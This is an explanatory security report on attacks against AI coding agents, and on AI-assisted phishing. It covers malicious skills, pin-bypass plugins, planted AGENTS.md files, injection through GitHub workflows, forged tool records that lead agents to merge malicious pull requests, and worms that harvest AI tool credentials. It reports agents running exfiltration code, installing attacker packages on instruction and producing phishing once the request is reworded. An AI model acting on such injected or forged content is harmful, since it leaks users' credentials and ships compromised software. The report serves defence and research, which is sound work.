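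These early campaigns deceived people at least as much as agents. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares them to ClickFix, a trick in which a page persuades the victim to run a harmful command, supposedly to fix or set something up. The skills' professional-looking documentation presented the malware as a required install.

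The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub (12%). By 16 February it had found 824, including fake security scanners, among more than 10,700 (under 8%). Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17% in OpenClaw's first weeks.

Those figures don't apply to skills in general, because Koi and Bitdefender counted during a campaign on ClawHub. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Rod Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, less than 0.2%. More than half of those came from one attacker. Researchers also differ in how much proof they require. The security company Snyk (2026) found a critical flaw in about 13% of skills, but that category includes honest mistakes such as a password left in a file.

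Removing a malicious skill often achieved little. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one that posed as the marketplace's management tool. It disappeared on 3 February, but a copy with a "1" added to the name was still available and had almost 100 installations. Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reports that new malicious OpenClaw skills were still appearing in June, two of them carrying password stealers for Macs. On 30 November, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported fake skills and plugins for Claude Code.

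### From a clean copy to a credential thief

Attackers can also publish a harmless skill and change it after people have installed it. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a July 2026 campaign that used this method against users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

On 2 July the attacker registered a web address that resembled Paperclip's, created a GitHub organisation with a similar name and copied the entire project, including its skills. By 5 July the copies were being installed from skills.sh, a public marketplace run by Vercel. The skill files were still identical to the genuine ones, so a review at that point would have found nothing wrong.

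On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide containing a malicious command. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide only if Paperclip was not yet installed or running. Skill authors often split instructions across several files so that the agent reads only what it needs, so this arrangement looked normal. In the guide, the attacker claimed that its method was the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine package.

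An agent that followed the guide downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program looked in 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and the settings of AI coding tools. It then sent whatever it found to the attacker.

The same attacker also put the password stealer into two packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. But the tampered skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks and repeatedly appeared on its trending list. More people watch PyPI for malware, and they know what malicious code looks like.

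Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of receiving Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that users still have to delete the skills from their own machines by hand. Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be reserving for later attacks.

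By 2 August the Paperclip family had more than 1.7 million installations, which TechRadar's headline calls downloads. The figure is the sum of several skills' public counters, which do not identify separate users. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installations on the trending list and all six listed skills together had 46,600, so their counts were almost equal. Later, several of the skills had nearly 300,000 each. This suggests that people usually installed the whole family at once and that the counters recorded each such installation several times. The true number of installations may therefore be closer to 300,000, and the number of people may be lower still, because one person or automated job can install a skill repeatedly.

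Zenity does not know how many people lost credentials. Even an exact count of users would not give the number of victims, because some people installed the skills before 11 July, and an agent on a machine where Paperclip was already running had no reason to open the setup guide. It is also unclear from the public counter whether the attacker raised it with automated installations. The count did make the listing look popular, which probably attracted more users.

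### Harmful code in a skill's examples

A skill can also get an agent to run harmful code without telling it to. Coding agents treat the examples in a skill's documentation as the correct way to do something and copy them into the programs they write. In one of the skills Qu and colleagues made to exploit this, an example for reading PDF files also sent the machine's environment variables, which often include keys, to a server with an official-sounding name. The example suppressed error messages, so the user would see only the PDF text.

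The researchers wrote 81 such skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 expand the set to 1,070. They loaded each skill into eight combinations of harness and model and asked the agent to urgently process a file with it. The table separates agents that only wrote the harmful code from those that also ran it.

| Harness and model | Wrote or ran the code | Ran it | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
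| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

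Qu and colleagues report a success rate of 11.6% to 33.5% for skills with hidden code, compared with 0% for skills that openly ordered the agent to run something. The contrast is weaker than it looks because they tested the open orders only in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and counted only code that ran. By the same measure in the same setup, the hidden code succeeded 2.3% of the time.

The 11.6% for Codex is also too low, because 61% of its runs crashed or timed out and counted as failed attacks. Among the runs that finished, Codex wrote or ran the harmful code in about 30%, and MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands did so in 76%.

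The researchers conclude that a harness's protections hardly matter when the model is well trained in safety. Their evidence is that only five skills that Sonnet 4.6 had refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands, compared with 219 for GLM-4.7. But the number of skills whose code Sonnet ran rose from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands. Sonnet had probably written most of that code in Claude Code too without running it, so the protection against running such code did not carry over to OpenHands, even though Sonnet's caution did.

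Short, ordinary code worked best. The only skill whose code all three models ran in Claude Code was a nine-line script that added the attacker's registry to the settings of Python's installer. Agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests similarly accepted untrusted registries from project files, but the script's change would also affect every later installation on the machine. A security scanner caught 90.7% of the 1,070 skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model, and these were mostly disguised as compliance reports or routine configuration.

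The study begins after the skill has reached the agent, so it doesn't show how often users would install one. Other tests found higher success rates. Daniel Vaughan cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 2,826 harmful skill files succeeded in about 96% of attempts on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. Qu and colleagues found a rate of 14.0% on Gemini CLI, so the success rate evidently depends on how researchers build the attack and define success. Newer models may not help much. In Vaughan's *ClawSentry* (2026), skill attacks that fitted their context succeeded against Codex in 39.6% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 39.9% with GPT-5.5.

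Qu and colleagues reported four problems to the vendors, who confirmed all of them. OpenHands added a warning to its system prompt that project content is untrusted, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had previously worked. Google confirmed that Gemini CLI automatically trusted a project's own settings when it ran unattended. The researchers credit Google with the second fix, which removed some permissions. OpenAI's disclosure programme confirmed that Codex could write poisoned installer settings without leaving its sandbox, which restricts where the agent writes but not what the files do. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code follows a skill's content as instructions without a separate permission prompt.

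### Two failures of marketplace checks

In late October 2026, a malicious version of the Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel. In such a tunnel, the victim's machine connects to the attacker's, and the attacker can then log in through that connection. This gets around firewalls that block only incoming connections.

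Cursor removed the malicious Claude Code-branded extension, version 2.1.313, according to Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). This did not clean machines where it was already installed, and Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) gives instructions for finding and removing what it left behind. The attack only required developers to trust a familiar name in the editor's own marketplace. It didn't have to fool a model, because an extension is an ordinary program.

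The second failure affected plugins that a marketplace had reviewed properly. Marketplaces pin each plugin to one commit so that its owner can't change it after review. A commit is a saved version of the project with an identifier calculated from its contents. Any change to the code produces a different identifier, so a pin should guarantee that users get the code the reviewers saw.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that four coding agents requested the pinned commit from a plugin's repository but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the repository could create a branch, a separately named line of development, with the pinned commit's identifier as its name. The agent then loaded the branch's code and reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this flaw.

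Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could replace an installed, harmless version with a malicious one without any action by the user. The attacker could be the original author or someone who had taken over the repository. AIR had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents by its own count.

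AIR reported the flaw in June. Rod Trent lists what each vendor had done when it became public.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not yet released a fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product and referred users to its successor, Antigravity |

Marketplaces could not solve the problem themselves, because the agent downloads the code. They could accept only plugins from hosts such as GitHub that forbid such branch names, but AIR notes that this would exclude other hosts the agents support and would not protect Gemini CLI. A simpler fix is for the agent to calculate the identifier of the code it downloaded and compare it with the pin.

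### Malicious connectors and planted instruction files

A malicious connector can steal data without misleading the model, because the agent hands over the data as part of its normal work. One of the first known cases was postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Its early versions worked as advertised. In September 2025, its publisher added a line of code that secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The message would have looked normal to the user, the agent and the recipient.

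An attacker can also add a connector to an agent that has none. Agents list their connectors in a settings file, and an entry can name a command that the agent runs at startup. Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* describes how a prompt injection in a project can rewrite this file as soon as a developer opens the project, which lets the attacker run code without a click. Kwon counts more than a dozen registered flaws of this type. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to register it as a flaw in their own tools, arguing that changing the file requires the user's explicit permission. Kwon objects that installing the editor usually counts as that permission.

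An attacker used a similar method in the October 2026 case described in Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*. The company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, an npm package known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from AGENTS.md, a text file in a Downloads folder. Codex loads files with that name as rule files.

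The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines. A section near the end had instructions for Codex to add a connector to its settings, and the command behind that connector installed the package. The file also had instructions for Codex to start a second session with its approval prompts and sandbox switched off. Because the settings apply to the whole machine, the connector would have started again in later sessions in any folder. Some worms also persist by altering the settings of agents and editors.

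*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that in the company's tests on an isolated machine, the planted file worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a program that opened a calculator in place of the malware, and the real package ran once. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, designed to redirect the agent's traffic to their server, and it leaked a login token in about half of the tests. Because the two rates come from different attacks, they don't show how much safer one agent is than the other. Neither David nor the company names the models.

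Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. Forever Security built a web page that saves such a file to Downloads without a click, but has no evidence that the attacker used one. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allowed the download and displayed a notification, while Brave prompted the user first. For the attack to work, the user must also start an agent in that folder, for example to tidy it up. According to Forever Security, about half of its customers run agents there, but these customers are companies, and the figure does not show how many of their employees do so.

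According to Forever Security, OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Vendors could still make the harness require the user's approval before the agent follows an instruction file for the first time, as operating systems do before running a program from the internet.

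## Attacks through agents that review, build and publish code

Maintainers have to read bug reports and pull requests from strangers, and some now let an agent read them first. On GitHub, such an agent usually runs inside GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs called workflows. A new issue (a bug report or request) can start one workflow, a pull request another, and a nightly timer a third that builds and publishes the software. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 AI-assisted components that projects use in these workflows to sort issues, review pull requests, change code and help with releases.

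An agent that reviews, builds or publishes code is an attractive target for attackers. Anyone with a GitHub account can write text that it reads, and the machines it runs on may hold credentials for changing or publishing the software. It also often runs without anyone to approve its commands.

The same study describes two ways to attack these workflows. In the first, a stranger's text enters the agent's prompt and the agent acts on it with its own tools. In the second, the workflow passes the agent's answer to a script, so an attacker who can influence the answer can also affect what the script does. Removing the agent's command-line access blocks only the first attack.

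*GitInject* (2026) ran eleven attack scenarios on real GitHub workflows in isolated repositories, with agents from four AI providers. At least one attack succeeded against each provider's agent. The most serious attacks exploited how a standard workflow step stores its login credential on the machine when it copies the repository there. Simulated tests would have missed this weakness because they don't model that step.

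Looking for hidden text is a poor way to find prompt injection attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), the first measurement of prompt injection on a code-hosting platform, found that most hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub came from projects steering their own agents.

### Forged records that replace a code review

An agent can approve a malicious change without obeying any injected instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) shows how an attacker can forge the facts the agent relies on.

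A tool's result mixes trustworthy facts, such as the name of a comment's author, with text that a stranger wrote, such as the comment itself. Punctuation or tags separate the two. If the stranger imitates those separators inside the comment, the model may read part of it as a second comment, apparently by a maintainer. Ordinary software avoids this mistake by following exact rules about where each part begins, but a model estimates the structure, so the imitation doesn't have to be exact. In tests that used dollar signs in place of quotation marks, GPT-5.2 still accepted the forgery 38.8% of the time.

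The attack on code review forges a whole step of the agent's work. A developer asks the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looks good. The agent first fetches the description, which the attacker wrote, and would normally fetch the changed code next. But the description includes a fake record of that next step, made to look like part of the agent's history and showing a harmless change. The model therefore treats the code as already read and merges the real change after reviewing only the fake one. In the demonstration, the fake change corrected a password field, while the real one added the attacker's script to the login page.

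This attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, though Choi and colleagues give no success rate. All three agents asked the developer for approval before merging, but Claude Code's request gave only the pull request number, and the displayed reasoning relied on the forged review. A developer who opened the pull request on GitHub would have seen the real code. The attacker also has to know how each product marks its tool calls. The researchers extracted this information from the models with jailbreaks, which they say are not guaranteed to succeed.

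In a second attack, the same agents ran a stranger's command because they mistook it for a maintainer's fix. In its approval request, Claude Code described the malicious package as the maintainer's suggestion.

The measured rates come from simpler tests. Six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families accepted forged data in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when it was in JSON, a common data format, and in 33.3% to 100% when it imitated the buttons of a web page. The researchers then tested a GPT-5.2 agent on simulated email, chat, banking and travel tasks. When the agent had no added defences, 108 attacks with forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for 935 older attacks that used injected instructions.

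| Defence | What it does | Success of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside material | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Adds unpredictable characters to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
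| CaMeL, without policies | Has a separate model without tools read outside material | 25.0% |
| Progent | Restricts actions with written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the origin of all data and limits its use | 0% |

Scanners that look for instructions miss these attacks because the forged data contains none. Checking the action against the user's request doesn't help much, because the user asked for that action. Strict CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 86.5% without it. Random labels and Progent kept completion of harmless tasks above 80%.

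These rates may not apply to the merge attack, because none of the tasks involved reviewing code and the tested attacks forged records inside a tool's result rather than whole tool calls. The merge attack may be easier to block, because the harness keeps an accurate log of the tools it has run. The harness could refuse to merge a pull request unless the log showed that the agent had fetched the code.

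Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. The developers of Nanobrowser, a browser agent that was vulnerable to a related attack, had not replied. Choi and colleagues don't mention any fixes.

There is little evidence that criminals fool AI reviewers in this way. North Korean attackers have published malicious npm packages, but in *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer*, Wes (2026) considers it unproven that they have got an AI reviewer to approve one. It is unknown how often anyone else has done so.

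### From an issue title to an unauthorised release

A case from February 2026 shows how a stranger's message can lead to a poisoned release. Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and the agent had access to a command line. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) worked out how an attacker could use that access to get Cline's publishing credentials.

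The workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt. An attacker could phrase the title as an instruction to install a package, and the package's installation script would run the attacker's code without the model seeing it. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude installed the package in every test.

This alone would not have let the attacker publish anything, because the workflow had no publishing credentials and could not change the code. But it and the workflow that published a test version every night shared a cache, which stores downloaded files for later jobs to reuse. A job can't overwrite cached files, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones once the cache exceeds 10 GB. The attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until the genuine files were deleted, then store poisoned ones under the same names. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow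 would load and run the poisoned files, giving them access to the publishing credentials, which could also be used to publish Cline's regular releases.

The attacker needed the AI agent only to run code in the first workflow. Anyone who could do that by other means could have poisoned the cache and stolen the credentials in the same way.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no response to this or his later messages. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow less than 30 minutes later, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026). Cline also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously to say they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

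On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only functional change was an installation script that also installed the agent platform OpenClaw. OpenClaw is not malware, but someone could have used the same token to publish a password stealer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. By then, users had downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data.

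The attacker probably got the token through the agent. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly jobs had failed in a way typical of Khan's public cache-poisoning tool. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says that a bug hunter found Khan's test material before Khan's report came out, then used it against Cline. Cline explains how an attacker could have stolen the token but presents no record of the theft.

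Cline has since removed the AI workflows, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and switched to publishing without long-lived keys. It says that letting a model run commands in a job that reads strangers' text is like letting every GitHub user run commands there.

### Nx: stealing secrets with the victims' own AI tools

In August 2025, an attacker had already broken into Nx, a set of tools for building software, through the title of a pull request, without an AI agent. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that an Nx workflow checked pull request titles and inserted them into a command. The attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title, and the workflow ran them. The workflow's permissions were broad enough for the attacker to start the publishing workflow with an altered script, which stole the npm token.

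Programmers can reliably fix this flaw, as they can SQL injection, by having the workflow treat the title as plain data. They have no equally reliable fix for the flaw in Cline's workflow, so it is safer to limit what the agent there can do.

On 26 August, the attacker published 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages, which are installed about six million times a week. The versions were available for four hours. An installation script collected tokens and other secrets and uploaded them to new public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

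The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts switched off and instructed it to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The tool can adapt the search to each machine, and the request may escape scanners that look for known malicious code. However, this step works only if the tool runs and the model follows the instructions.

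Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well the AI search worked. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refusals were more common after the attacker rewrote the request to mention penetration testing (an authorised break-in test). Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because it could read only the current project's folder. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI search led to data theft in less than a quarter of cases, and Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files it produced.

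The conventional code did far more damage, and none of the steps that caused that damage needed AI. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and investigators verified over 2,000 of those secrets. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public across at least 480 accounts.

GitHub took down the first public repositories, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. Over 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked when Wiz published its analysis.

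### Shai-Hulud: malware that publishes itself

Three weeks after the Nx attack, someone started a self-spreading worm using tokens that their owners had not replaced. Datadog Security Labs reports that the group behind the Nx attack was probably responsible. The worm put stolen credentials in public repositories named Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, and became known by that name.

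The worm starts when a developer installs an infected package. It searches the machine for credentials, including tokens for npm, GitHub and cloud services. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, it then logs in to npm as that developer, adds its code to the developer's other packages and publishes new versions. Some of the people who install those versions maintain packages themselves, and the worm spreads to those packages too. The worm doesn't need an AI agent, but an agent that installs dependencies on its own is another way for an infected package to reach a machine with credentials.

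Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, some of them from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA put the number at more than 500. The attackers also made private repositories public, as they had after the Nx attack, and disrupted work on thousands of projects, according to Datadog Security Labs.

Similar worms returned in the spring of 2026. Aikido (2026) lists attacks on packages from the password manager Bitwarden on 22 April and the software company SAP on 29 April. On 12 May, a wave of attacks infected over 160 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. That day, a group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code and encouraged others to run their own campaigns.

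One of the largest of these attacks, the ChainDrop worm, came on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library, and that the worm spread to more than 430 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a count three times as high, although both articles draw on Aikido's research. The two billion installations are the packages' normal monthly total, mostly from before the attack, so they don't show how many people installed an infected version.

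In *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, Rod Trent (2026) describes supply-chain worm campaigns as ordinary by October. The worms have also begun to collect more from people who use AI. By September, Shai-Hulud was searching 469 locations for credentials, including AI tool settings, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

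### Miasma: settings files that run code

Miasma, a variant from June 2026, spread through both packages and source code. Tenable counted at least 89 infected npm packages in three waves between 1 and 5 June. The first wave hit Red Hat. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (Red Hat, 2026) traces this wave to a GitHub account that the attacker had compromised through a malicious VS Code extension. On 29 May, the attacker used the account to inject malicious code into Red Hat's packages.

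On 1 June, the attacker published 96 malicious versions of 32 packages. Each version carried valid provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that built it. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) explains that npm checked the repository and the name of the workflow file but not the branch, so the attacker could rewrite the workflow on a new branch and still get a genuine signature. Red Hat found no infected version in any of its products and closed the case on 17 June.

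In source code, Miasma used settings files in the project's folder that can make an editor, coding agent or package tool run a command. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) found that the attackers had used seven kinds of these files. Those for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code run the command when someone opens the folder or starts a session. Those for the package tools npm, Composer and Bundler run it when someone installs dependencies or runs tests. Every command started the same hidden program, which searched for credentials.

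Most of the editors and agents first prompt the user once to confirm that they trust the folder, but SafeDep says that developers click through without reading. The harness then runs the command without input from the model, so a model better at recognising attacks would not help. The attack doesn't need an AI agent, since ordinary programs such as VS Code and npm can also start the command, but coding agents have increased the number of programs that will.

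GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. Smaller projects often stayed infected. On 5 June, SafeDep published a list of 123 infected repositories, and six days later, 86 of them still contained the malware. A new search found others, bringing the total on 11 June to 123 live infections across 56 accounts, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*. These included a bank's website and university students' coursework. The number of developers who lost credentials by opening an infected repository is unknown.

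The infections lasted because the worm copied itself to every branch it could reach and disguised its commits. Maintainers who cleaned the main branch often left copies on the others. SafeDep catalogued 808 malicious commits, and all but three carried the name of a real maintainer. Many also had false dates, some as early as 2013, which made them blend into the branch's history.

Replacing credentials did not always keep the attackers out. One maintainer changed his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but in June the attackers got in with a GitHub token from January. Each of his logins had created a separate token under a single authorisation for GitHub's command-line program. He had never revoked that authorisation, so the old token still worked.

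Uninstalling a package does not remove the malware from a copied repository. SafeDep advises developers to search every branch for the hidden program before opening the folder, and to review changes to editor and agent settings as carefully as changes to code.

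## How attackers use AI to deceive people

Attackers also use AI to deceive people directly when they want a maintainer's login or a company's money. Phishing was already effective before language models existed, so AI's effect depends on which parts of the work it makes cheaper or more convincing.

### What AI changes at each stage

The five stages of a phishing campaign are choosing targets, gathering facts about them, writing messages, answering replies and turning the result into money. Without AI, attackers mostly had to choose between sending one generic message to thousands of people and tailoring a few messages to individuals, which is called spear phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) cites an estimate by Barracuda that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches.

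| Stage | What AI changes | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Ordinary employees become worth a tailored message, because each one costs a few cents | Needs working addresses |
| Gathering facts | A model searches the web and writes a profile of each person | Some people have common names or little about them online |
| Writing | Fluent, personal messages in many languages | Models sometimes refuse |
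| Replying | One criminal can keep up many conversations for weeks | Victims may ask for a call or a meeting |
| Cashing in | Little that anyone has measured | Banks' checks, and the need for accounts to receive the money |

### An experiment with models from 2024

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested the research and writing stages on 101 people in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. The journal version came out in February 2026, but the models are as old as the first version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, from December 2024.

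The researchers recruited volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each $5. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing. Each volunteer gave an affiliation and a field of work, then received one of four kinds of email, chosen at random.

| Email | How the researchers made it | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted an ordinary spam email about a research workshop | 12% |
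| Human expert | Wrote one email themselves, following guides to persuasion, that offered a place in a research project | 54% |
| AI | Had GPT-4o research each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the email | 54% |
| AI with human help | Did the same, but corrected the research or the text where needed | 56% |

The AI tool produced an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases. In 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. The sign-up details helped it find the right person, so an attacker with only a name would probably do worse. When two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of research. The automated version cost about four cents per email.

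Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the request called it an email. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also hinder honest users.

Each group had only about 25 members, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be between about 35% and 71%. The experiment shows that the AI emails drew more clicks than ordinary spam, but it is too small to show that they match the expert emails. A formatting mistake also turned a long stretch of text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the correct version.

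A click often leads to a loss, but not always. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, employees took dangerous steps, such as entering a password, almost three-quarters as often as they clicked.

### What the cost calculation assumes

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would earn. The expected profit per email is

m × p × q − (w × t + C)

where m is the payoff from a successful attack ($136), p the chance of a click, q the chance that a click brings in money, w the hourly wage the attacker gives up, t the hours spent on the email and C the running costs. Nobody has good data on q, so the researchers borrowed low, middle and high conversion rates from online marketing (0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%).

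At the middle rate, an email brings in about $1.70 whether an expert or an AI wrote it. An expert spends 30 minutes on each email, which costs $17.28 at US wages, so each one loses more than $15. An AI email takes one minute of the attacker's time and five cents in running costs, leaving a profit of about $1.09. Per hour of work, an expert loses $31.10, while an attacker using AI makes $65.70. Nearly all of the difference comes from the time saved.

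This comparison is unfair to the experts. They wrote one email for the whole group, but the calculation includes 30 minutes for every copy. Divided among 24 recipients, 30 minutes is 75 seconds each, hardly more than the AI's one minute. Heiding and colleagues reasonably argue that a shared email works only on a small group of similar people, but that is the kind of group they tested.

The researchers left out the work of turning a click into money, which they say probably makes phishing look too profitable. They estimate that building the AI tool costs $16,120. To recover that at global average wages, an attacker would need to target 2,832 people at the high conversion rate or 45,860 at the low one. Their estimate that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable depends on these assumptions.

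### Whether models can spot such emails

The same study also tested whether AI could detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. It recognised every AI-written email but only 81% of ordinary phishing from public collections. GPT-4o caught 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to volunteers.

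Only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail, too many for practical use, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 18. The test therefore measures Claude's ability to catch phishing much better than it measures how often Claude would interrupt normal work.

A model's instructions also affect how well it detects phishing. In an initial test, models detected more phishing when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that agents handling email could fail more than 97% of the time when someone deliberately optimised their system prompt to make them fail.

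### A larger trial with small models

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Starting with only email addresses, they found public information on 4,010 people. Small open models, which an attacker can run without any AI company noticing, turned the search results into profiles and wrote the phishing emails. The process cost about $0.03 per email.

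AI-personalised emails drew clicks from 10.0% of the employees who were sent them, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with the same kind of information and seven minutes for each, and these had the highest click rate, at 24.2%.

The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked less often on emails of any kind. The smaller groups of people who had public information and also received generic emails make a fairer comparison.

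| Public information about the employee | AI-personalised | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among comparable people, personalised emails were clicked roughly one and a half to two times as often as generic ones. This estimate is also uncertain, because each generic email in the first three rows went to only about 100 people.

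Employees with the most public information about them were the hardest to fool. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and put fewer concrete details in the emails. These employees may also be more careful in general, but their click rates on generic emails only weakly support that.

In the German trial, the human-written emails were more than twice as effective as the AI ones, whereas Heiding and colleagues found no difference. This is probably due in large part to the models, since Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was far more capable than the small models in the German trial. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites another university study, of 9,000 people. In that study, AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

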